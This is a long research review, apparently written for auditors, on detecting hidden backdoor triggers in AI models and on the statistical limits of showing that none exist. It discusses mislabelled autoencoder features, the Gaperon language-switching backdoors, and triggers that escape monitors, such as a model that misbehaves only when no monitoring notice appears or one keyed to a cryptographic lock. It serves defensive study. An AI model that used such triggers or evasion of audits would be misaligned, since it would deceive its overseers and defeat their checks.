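The "dishcloth and toaster" label fits the original images almost perfectly, yet on new pictures the neuron fires less often for dishcloths and toasters than for other things. The coverage score helps explain this. It is the share of examples that a label sorts correctly, and it counts a negative example as correct whenever the knowledge base does not entail that the label applies. Under this closed-world reading, an image counts as having no crosswalk if nobody listed one, and the team later found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete for its purposes. The score is also easy to inflate when negative examples far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a concept that matched no image would score 0.99.

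Testing the labels on new pictures revealed those with poor recall. But the confirmation rule doesn't check whether a neuron stays inactive on pictures that don't match its label, so "building" passed even though its neuron fires on nearly three quarters of the pictures without buildings.

In a follow-up, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) tested on held-back pictures whether each neuron fires more strongly on its own label's pictures than on others. Of the 20 neurons with confirmed labels, 19 passed and the building neuron failed. Saying that a neuron fires more strongly on its label's pictures is a much weaker claim than saying it fires only on them. The crosswalk neuron passed easily, but many of the other pictures that made it fire showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes or plants. It fired on 48% of the pictures the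 researchers had found by searching for bushes.

The threshold matters a great deal here. The 2023 paper says that 72.3% of other pictures push the building neuron above 80% of its maximum. A later paper from the same team says that 72.3% push it above zero and only 2.3% push it above 60% of its maximum. Any picture that passes 80% also passes 60%, so the 2023 description is presumably a slip. The neuron hardly distinguishes buildings if any activation counts as firing, but few other pictures make it fire strongly.

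### Turning "only" into a probability

That later paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), gives each label an error margin, the share of pictures without the labelled object that activate the neuron above a given threshold. For the central-reservation neuron, the margin is 85.0% for any activation above zero, 58.0% above a fifth of the maximum, 19.7% above two fifths and 2.9% above three fifths. A high threshold removes most false alarms but also misses more real central reservations.

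Requiring several neurons to fire together has a similar effect. Neuron 22 alone fires on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of other pictures. If neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 must all fire, the rates fall to 80.6% and 13.1%. In the sample, no picture of anything else activated all four above 60% of their maximum.

The researchers measured these margins on Google images and checked them on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying online workers to add missing annotations. They tested 132 margins, covering 33 labels at four thresholds, and in 72 cases a statistical test favoured lower activation on ADE20K. But some margins were higher there. For the crosswalk label at two fifths of the maximum, the margin rose from 1.5% on Google images to 9.8% on ADE20K. An auditor who quoted the Google figure as an upper limit for all photographs would have understated the ADE20K margin by a factor of more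 than six.

The paper also misreads what an error margin means for a single detection. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", passes a fifth of its maximum on 12.4% of the pictures without a buffet. Dalal and colleagues conclude that when the neuron fires this strongly, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the chance of firing when there is no buffet, and a user who sees the neuron fire wants the chance that there is no buffet. If $f$ is the false-positive rate, $r$ is recall and $\pi$ is the share of pictures that show a buffet, that chance is

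$$P(\text{no buffet} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + r\pi}$$

The neuron fires at all on 83.6% of buffet pictures, so $r$ is at most 83.6% at this threshold. If half of all pictures show a buffet, at least 13% of detections are wrong. That share rises to at least 57% if one picture in ten shows a buffet, and to at least 94% if one in a hundred does. Hidden triggers are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so most of a feature's detections can be false alarms even if its false-positive rate is tiny.

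When used correctly, an error margin is still better than a bare label. If the margin is above zero, the claim "fires only on buffets" is false. Other people can test the claim that replaces it, which gives a rate for a stated threshold and kind of picture.

### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide components that are easier to label simply than neurons are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes neurons that respond to unrelated things. One in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail, and argued that several were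 "functionally specific causal units". They also set a demanding standard for labels, under which a description of when a feature fires should make sense on diverse data, which could include artificial examples made to test it.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The paper grades features for specificity from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature).

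In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these results on Llama 3.1, an open model, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they wrote sentences for each of the four grades, the feature's activation rose with each grade.

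Other labels did not match what their features fired on. A feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature fired on "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. One labelled as references to climate change fired on 96.67% of all tokens.

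A language model wrote these labels after reading passages in which each feature fired. In ordinary writing, "coff" is probably the start of "coffee" far more often than of "coffin", so the labelling model may never have seen the exception. An auditor could easily miss it too, because sentences about cappuccino would make the feature fire and sentences about quantum physics would not, as the label predicts. To catch the mistake, the auditor has to think of a rival explanation, such as "fires on these four letters", and test an input for which the two explanations predict different results.

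The study doesn't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues lacked the resources for a representative survey of the about one million features in these autoencoders, so they chose examples to illustrate problems. A feature with a wrong label can still be useful, since a different label, such as "fires on the token 'coff'", might be quite accurate. But people use labels to choose which features to monitor. The researchers took five coffee-related features from layer 18 and wrote ten words or phrases to match each feature's description. The intended feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five lists.

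### Neurons that respond to what is missing

So far, every test has looked for inputs that make a component fire. This approach gives an incomplete picture of a component that fires because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define the idea by comparing the same input with and without a concept. A neuron encodes the absence of the concept if adding it lowers the neuron's activation:

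$$f(x \text{ with the concept}) < f(x \text{ without it})$$

Two connections are enough to produce such a neuron. One with a positive weight raises the neuron's activation when, for example, Border Collie features are present, and another with a negative weight lowers it when Leonberger features are present. The neuron then responds to "Border Collie and not Leonberger". If a researcher collects the images that activate it most, they will all show Border Collies, and the researcher won't be able to tell from them that Leonberger features lower the activation.

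To test whether real image classifiers do this, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern) in a model's last main layer. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch and 2.68 with a random one. With a patch taken from the images that activated the channel least, it fell to 0.94. A second model, ResNet-50, showed a similar pattern, and a third model, with a different design, showed a smaller drop.

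They also showed that people can overlook this effect when they try to repair a model. They trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. The model learned to use the patch. A standard correction stopped it from treating a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, and its accuracy recovered on pictures without patches. But when the researchers put patches beside malignant lesions, the model classified only 17% of them correctly, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Also correcting for the patch's absence raised this only to 43%.

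The same thing could happen with a backdoor. Suppose a model behaves badly unless the prompt mentions that people are monitoring it, so that the trigger is the absence of this notice. The texts that most activate the relevant neuron might have nothing obvious in common, whereas the texts that activate it least would all contain the notice. An auditor could therefore search for low activation as well as high, but would have to read the value before the model or autoencoder replaces negative numbers with zero, because afterwards a suppressed component looks the same as an idle one. Hesse and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

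### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

An auditor can also miss a backdoor by expecting it to look unusual inside the model. Two relevant 2026 studies of the Gaperon models seem to conflict on where the trigger's signal travels.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. The researchers ran prompts that ended in a fake Latin trigger. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the right French or German continuation became. This identified the ten heads that matter most to the trigger. A similar comparison between English text and text in other languages identified the ten that matter most to ordinary language choice. Three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model's size and the language, where chance would give almost none.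 The researchers conclude that a defence that looks for abnormal activations can miss such triggers, and suggest monitoring the heads known to handle language.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* suggests that monitoring for signs of French could fail too. The paper traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model. By about the eighth layer, attention heads gather the signal at the last token of the phrase. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where language classifiers miss it. The feed-forward part of the last layer turns it into French and accounts for about 63% of the measured effect.

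The researchers say the hidden signal is at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in many of the relevant layers. Their better evidence is that corrupting the activations at that one token, in any layer, stops the switch to French. The signal must therefore be present even in layers where the classifiers can't detect it.

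Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the layers each study describes. For French in this model, the heads most clearly used for both the trigger and ordinary language are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output and near where the second team finds the trigger's signal merging with ordinary French. Some disagreement remains, because the second team found little sign that any component between layers 8 and 30 strengthens the signal, apart from an unstable contribution of about 22% from attention in layer 17. The teams used different measures, which may explain the difference.

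In September 2026 Antoun and colleagues combined both results by describing three roles for features. Some detect the phrase, others carry its signal onward, and others respond to the output language once it has been determined. This is why feature 62731 can detect the phrase perfectly without controlling the output. The best French feature in the last layer fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. It mostly promotes common French words, and amplifying it produced French in at most 3% of attempts. An auditor who found this feature could easily mistake a sign of French output for the backdoor.

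An auditor who turned up each feature in turn and watched for strange behaviour would also miss the German trigger. In the layers Antoun and colleagues tested this way, turning up features that detect the trigger produced German in at most 1% of attempts. Yet in one of their autoencoders, removing such features cut the rate of German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero. Removing features reveals this backdoor only to an auditor who already has the trigger phrase to test with.

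The claim "this feature is the backdoor" is too vague to test. It could mean that the feature detects the trigger, that the behaviour depends on the feature, or that the feature can produce the behaviour by itself, and each of these needs a different experiment.

### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the hope of avoiding this search by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls it an "ambitious dream" of interpretability. The dream is to explain the model's computations in terms of these features, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive people.

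Checking every feature is appealing because nobody can test every prompt, but computers could work through a list of features, which might run to millions or billions. The argument needs three premises: the list contains every feature that affects the model's behaviour, someone has correctly checked that each feature is harmless, and features that are harmless individually don't produce harmful behaviour together.

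The coffee feature and the Gaperon detectors show how hard it is to check a feature correctly. The combination premise is also doubtful, since the Gaperon triggers work partly through heads that choose languages in the ordinary way. Even if every listed feature were checked perfectly, the checks would not cover features missing from the list, so the argument also needs a statement that the list is complete.

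Current evidence gives little support for such a statement. The largest autoencoder in Anthropic's 2024 work had about 34 million features and covered only one point in the middle of the model. According to Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic believed this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, and didn't define precisely what a complete set would be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that no general theorem shows that the features an autoencoder recovers are unique and complete. It adds that failing to find a clean feature for something doesn't prove that the model has no internal variable for it. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or training text.

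*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that the plan of checking every feature relies on a strong version of the idea that models are made of features. Some of a model's computation may not take that form, in which case no list of features would cover all of it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state premises like these openly. An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. For sparse autoencoders, they list four:

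- The autoencoder recovers the directions the model really uses.
- Its features do not break down into simpler ones.
- Each feature stands for one concept.
- The features include everything that matters causally.

In a 2025 experiment, about a third of the features in a large autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data. This suggests that the smaller autoencoder's set of features was incomplete, and the larger one's may be too.

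Lin and Liu also examined how often interpretability papers disclose such assumptions. None of the ten papers they coded in detail had a section devoted to them. They report the same result for a sample of 30, but for that sample the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract that doesn't mention a section on assumptions is weak evidence that the paper lacks one, so this "0 out of 30" is itself a closed-world inference. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on these counts. They ask researchers who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

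The strongest defence of the method is that most uses of autoencoders don't need a complete list of features. If an auditor removes a feature and the hidden behaviour stops, that result holds even if the autoencoder missed many other features. Removing residual-stream features almost completely disabled Gaperon's French trigger, for example. A mistaken label, such as "coffee" for "coff", can also be corrected. Defenders can fairly add that enumerative safety was always a long-term aim, and that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2023 that some of their features might still mix several meanings.

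This is a good defence of autoencoders for finding things, but it doesn't help an auditor who has found nothing and wants to conclude that there is nothing to find. That conclusion requires a complete list of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* addresses part of this problem. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. Identifiability would make an auditor's list reproducible, but two runs could still omit the same feature.

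## Reading a sample in which no trigger appeared

An auditor without a complete list of features can still run a large sample of prompts and count how many switch on the hidden behaviour. If none do, the auditor can estimate an upper limit on how often triggers occur in similar prompts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a randomly drawn prompt contains a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, and the test notices every trigger it meets. One prompt has no trigger with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so $m$ independent prompts all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

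$$(1-\varepsilon)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/m$, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no trigger. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.

With small samples, the exact formula gives a slightly tighter limit than the shortcut. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 tested components and gives an upper limit of 13.9%, where the shortcut would give 15%. The same formula works at other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error, needs 45 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

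If an auditor runs 300,000 prompts through a model and sees no hidden behaviour, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If the model's users send ten million prompts a day, that limit still allows 100 activations a day. To lower it to one a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean prompts, because making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts.

For rarer triggers, the auditor should expect a clean result whether or not the trigger exists. If it appears in one prompt in a million, a sample of 300,000 prompts will miss it 74% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed testing budget, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The model's harm rate depends on what the auditor counts as harm. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers will record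 more events, which may raise the rate enough to be detectable within the budget.

An auditor who has already found some triggers can ask what total probability the unseen ones have. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies upper limits on this probability for failure modes. The limits depend partly on how many modes testers have seen exactly once, because many such modes suggest that others remain unseen. To check the limits, the researchers treated 4,961 recorded sessions as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 3,000, so they knew exactly what each sample had missed.

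### Which prompts the limit covers

The rule of three applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. The reviewer of feature 62731 had 100,000 training texts that never activated it, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000. But triggered texts make up about 20 in 100,000 of Gaperon's ordinary training mixture, nearly seven times the limit. The limit is correct for the filtered texts, which contain no triggers. A random sample of 100,000 texts from the ordinary mixture would contain about 20 triggered texts on average, and the chance of it containing none is about two in a billion.

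The prompts must also be independent. If the auditor wrote 300 prompts and produced 1,000 slight variations of each, the 300,000 results might carry little more information than the original 300. In the worst case, the limit would be 1% instead of 0.001%.

Published test results often have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looks at zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the tests in Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly as $m$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less useful, and it may also be rounded.

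Finally, the test may fail to detect some triggers in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the upper limit on the share of triggered prompts doubles to $6/m$.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what happens when tests differ from real use. It uses $\varepsilon$ for the highest rate at which triggers appear in the evaluation prompts and $\delta$ for the lowest rate at which they appear after deployment. In one of its examples, a self-driving car's test data may contain hardly any snow, but a customer in a snowy region drives through it on nearly every trip.

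The analysis compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on triggers. Let $L$ be the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' deployment risks then differ by at least $\delta L$. A passive tester, who draws $m$ prompts at random from the evaluation set, gets matching results from both models unless a trigger turns up. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating deployment risk from those results has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

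$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose triggers appear in one evaluation prompt in a million and one deployment prompt in ten, and every activation does the maximum harm, so $L = 1$. The safe model's risk is zero and the unsafe model's is 10%. After 300,000 tests, the bound on the error is $0.025 \times 0.74$, or about 1.9 percentage points. The actual error is somewhat larger. When the two models give identical test results, the best compromise is to guess a risk of 5%, which is five percentage points off for either model. A slightly sharper version of the proof replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2.

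Nearly all of this error comes from assuming that $\delta$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. If deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, so that $\delta = \varepsilon$, the bound after 300,000 tests cannot exceed about three in ten million. The tests contain no information about $\delta$, so an auditor has to learn about it from other sources, such as who will use the model and whether any of them might know a trigger.

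Choosing prompts cleverly doesn't always help. Srivastava's second bound covers an adaptive tester, who picks each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. The proof scatters triggers over the possible inputs by a random rule, so that every new prompt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one, no matter how the tester chose it. After $m$ prompts the chance of having found a trigger is at most $m\varepsilon$, and the worst-case average error is at least

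$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, the search has at most a 30% chance of success, but the error bound is only about two in ten million because randomly scattered triggers are as rare in deployment as in testing. The limit on finding them is more relevant to an auditor, although it applies to triggers with no pattern. Gaperon's French trigger has some pattern, since its three Latin words also work in other orders. The theorem doesn't rule out that an adaptive search might use such partial successes.

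Turning the passive calculation around gives the number of tests needed for a chosen chance of detection. To find a trigger with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to draw

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

prompts at random. For a trigger in one prompt in a thousand, the first hit takes 1,000 prompts on average. Srivastava gives 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit and 4,606 for 99%. At one in 100,000, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 prompts, which is the rule of three again.

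The two rates can be very far apart, as Srivastava shows with a hypothetical model that contains a cryptographic lock and misbehaves only when a prompt includes a matching pair of codes. Someone with the secret key can make matching pairs at will, so every prompt they send can be a trigger. With 128-bit codes, a random pair matches about three times in $10^{39}$, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no practical amount of testing from outside would distinguish the model from a safe one. The proof assumes that testers can't run the lock's checking function themselves, since anyone who can run it can immediately make a matching pair.

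### Adding a probe

Srivastava then gives the auditor access to the model's internals through a probe, a classifier that reads activations and flags inputs it takes to be triggered. Its specificity $\alpha_0$ is the share of untriggered inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and its sensitivity $\alpha_1$ is the share of triggered inputs that it correctly flags. The two combine into one measure of quality:

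$$\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$$

A perfect probe has $\gamma = 1$ and random guessing gives 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has $\gamma = 0.8$. To estimate deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the theorem asks for this many deployment samples, and as many evaluation samples:

$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

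An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 987,000 of each with a perfect probe and 1.5 million with $\gamma = 0.8$. An estimate within 1 in 100,000 would require nearly a trillion with a perfect probe.

The trigger rate $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in this formula, but that doesn't show that probing solves the problem of rare triggers, because the auditor now has samples from deployment, which the earlier testers did not. Anyone who has such samples and can judge the model's answers to them could average the harm without a probe. A standard inequality shows that about 18,400 samples are enough for the same one-point accuracy. A probe would be more useful to an auditor who can read activations on real traffic but can't judge the answers, perhaps because the harm happens later, where the auditor can't see it.

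The theorem's correction for the probe's mistakes also fails when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and 1% of inputs are triggered, with harm 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The probe flags 10.8% of inputs, and only one in twelve of these is triggered. Srivastava's formula should recover a harm of 1 for triggered inputs, but even with unlimited data it gives about 0.09. The estimated overall risk is −0.8%, when the true risk is 1%. The proof weights the average losses by the shares of flagged and unflagged inputs, but the estimator omits those weights. An auditor therefore shouldn't plan a study around this sample size, although the bounds for testing from outside are unaffected.

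### Estimating rates too small to sample

If ordinary sampling would need too many prompts, an auditor can try to make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea, which statisticians call importance sampling. The auditor replaces the original distribution of prompts $p$ with another, $q$, that favours prompts likely to cause the behaviour, and weights each hit by how much rarer it was originally:

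$$P_p(\text{hit}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a hit}]\right]$$

Suppose triggered prompts are 10,000 times as common under $q$ as under $p$, and 100 of 10,000 prompts drawn from $q$ are hits. Each hit is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimated rate under $p$ is one in a million. Sampling directly from $p$ would take about 100 million prompts to get 100 hits.

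Wu and Hilton used three small models with one, two and four layers. The rare event they studied was a model choosing a particular target token as the most likely next token after a random prompt. The prompts were of eight kinds, such as strings of Python tokens. They first ran about four billion prompts of each kind to learn the true rates, and chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

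*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two importance-sampling methods with two that extrapolate from the model's activations. Importance sampling did best overall. The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts, which it assumes vary independently. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

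Importance sampling still has to find examples. Wu and Hilton point out that if a model computed a secure hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A method that searches for examples would estimate that probability as zero because, like a search for triggers that finds nothing, it would fail to find inputs that may exist.

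Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, on the same benchmark, importance sampling often found no hits for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. The 2024 comparison had partly hidden this problem because its scoring adjusted every estimate, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

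Their own method estimates the event's probability in stages. If the event lies beyond six thresholds, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it, the overall rate is one in a million, but no stage has to estimate a rate below one in ten. The method works on activations instead of text, and draws them from a distribution fitted to real ones. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered across targets, and some of the worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For an auditor who wants to claim that triggers are very rare, an overestimate is the safer error.

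Avoiding the search altogether would require calculating rates from a model's weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something similar for simple networks with random weights, by tracking how the spread of activations changes from layer to layer. Its guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it doesn't cover a model with a planted backdoor, whose weights aren't random.

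### Rare answers to a single prompt

Several newer methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model would answer it harmfully. Checking one answer per prompt can miss harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Their method draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harm, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. It matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

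Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights to make the event more likely. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, a small older model, estimates from 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of runs, on average. Training the altered model doesn't require examples of the event, but the model may learn to produce only some versions of it. Its estimate will then usually be too low, even if it produces many hits. Similarly, in a search over prompts, a sampler that had learned to produce Gaperon's French trigger might never produce the German one.

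Even a method that is correct on average can return zero most of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers at once, copy the partial answers that look promising, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is unbiased regardless of how the promising answers are chosen. In a test where the true rate was about one in 80,000, choosing them at random gave an estimate of zero in around nine runs in ten, and occasional large overestimates kept the average correct. Choosing them using the model's activations cut the share of zeros to between 3% and 9%.

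These tools can show that a prompt which looks safe sometimes gets a harmful answer, but they provide little evidence about other prompts, and an auditor looking for hidden triggers needs to know about those. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer was exactly zero, but the riskiest rewording got one 14% of the time. The rewordings weren't designed as attacks, and a trigger phrase can change a prompt far more than a paraphrase does.

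### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to measure risk on a small set of prompts and forecast it for a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare prompts with such scores are. They then extend the line to forecast scores for rarer prompts.

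Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time. The method's forecasts are useful, but the researchers drew both sets of prompts from the same distribution and never extrapolated by more than a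 factor of 1,000.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the line stays straight as far as the forecast reaches, which is false for several common distributions. The second is that the small set includes the kinds of task that produce the highest scores in deployment. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear in the small set but common enough to appear in the large one, the forecast can be far too low.

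A trigger is such a case. If one prompt in 100,000 contains it, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none, and its ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts. The forecast for 100,000 prompts might be the 1.7% in the example. But there is a 63% chance that those prompts include the trigger, and a backdoor like Gaperon's works more than 98% of the time when triggered. Extrapolating from ordinary prompts can predict a risk that grows gradually from prompt to prompt, but not behaviour that is switched on by a phrase absent from those prompts.

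### The older argument about software

Engineers faced the limits of the rule of three long before language models existed. Life-critical systems have traditionally needed a probability of failure of about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for missions of one to ten hours. The strictest level of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, sets a limit of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour for systems that run continuously. Testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 34 years.

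Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. Engineers can fit a curve to the falling failure rate as they fix bugs, calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, or point to good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that each kind of evidence has limits, and that combining them lets an engineer justify a higher level of reliability, but still not a high enough one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself describes such reliability as very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

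NASA researchers reached a similar conclusion about analysis both with and without a model of the software's internal structure. The usual hope for a structural model is that two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses will fail together only once in 100 million. That calculation assumes the failures are independent. Checking this directly would require measuring how often both programs fail at once, which takes as many tests as the calculation was meant to avoid.

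A prompt to a language model may take seconds, and auditors can run many at once, so three billion clean prompts is a more realistic target than three billion hours of flight. Wu and Hilton needed more than four billion runs for each kind of prompt to learn the true rates, although their models were tiny. Testing an AI agent on that many tasks would again take billions of hours if each task lasted for hours. The tests must also still resemble real use, which is harder to achieve when an attacker chooses the input.

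### Combining clean tests with prior evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the auditor knew before testing, which a Bayesian calculation can include. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that experts can rarely be certain that a system is safe, so a safety argument should state their confidence and treat it formally.

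Suppose an expert has examined how developers trained a model and is 90% sure that no trigger occurs in the population of prompts that the auditor will sample. If the expert is wrong, triggers appear at rate $\varepsilon$. After $m$ clean prompts, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{no trigger} \mid m \text{ clean}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1(1-\varepsilon)^m}$$

With 300,000 clean prompts, the result depends heavily on how rare the trigger would be:

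| Rate if a trigger exists | Chance that all 300,000 prompts miss it | Confidence in "no trigger" after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1 in a million | 74% | 92.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 97% | 90.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.97% | 90.0% |

For the rarest triggers, the test results barely change what the expert believed beforehand. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery will choose one of these triggers, which are at the bottom of the table.

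Prior evidence is more useful for a claim about the rate. If the expert can't say how rare a trigger would be, the auditor can assume whichever rate gives the worst result. After 300,000 clean prompts, the chance that the next one contains a trigger is then at most about 1 in 7.6 million. Someone who started by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate that chance at 1 in 300,000. At ten million prompts a day, the prior evidence lowers the expected number of activations from 33 to at most about 1.3.

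That improvement comes entirely from the initial 90%. If the expert had been only 50% sure, the worst case would be about nine activations a day. A developer with full records of its training data might be able to justify starting at 90% for triggers planted on purpose, but someone who downloaded the weights from an unknown source could not. The 90% also has to come from evidence other than the clean prompts, or the calculation would count them twice. The result still applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample.

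## Testing the search on models with planted triggers

Besides running random prompts, auditors interview models, steer them and scan their internals. When such a search finds nothing, they have no simple formula like the rule of three for how strong that evidence is. They can measure its strength by running the same search on models in which researchers have planted triggers. The share of planted triggers that the search finds is its detection rate.

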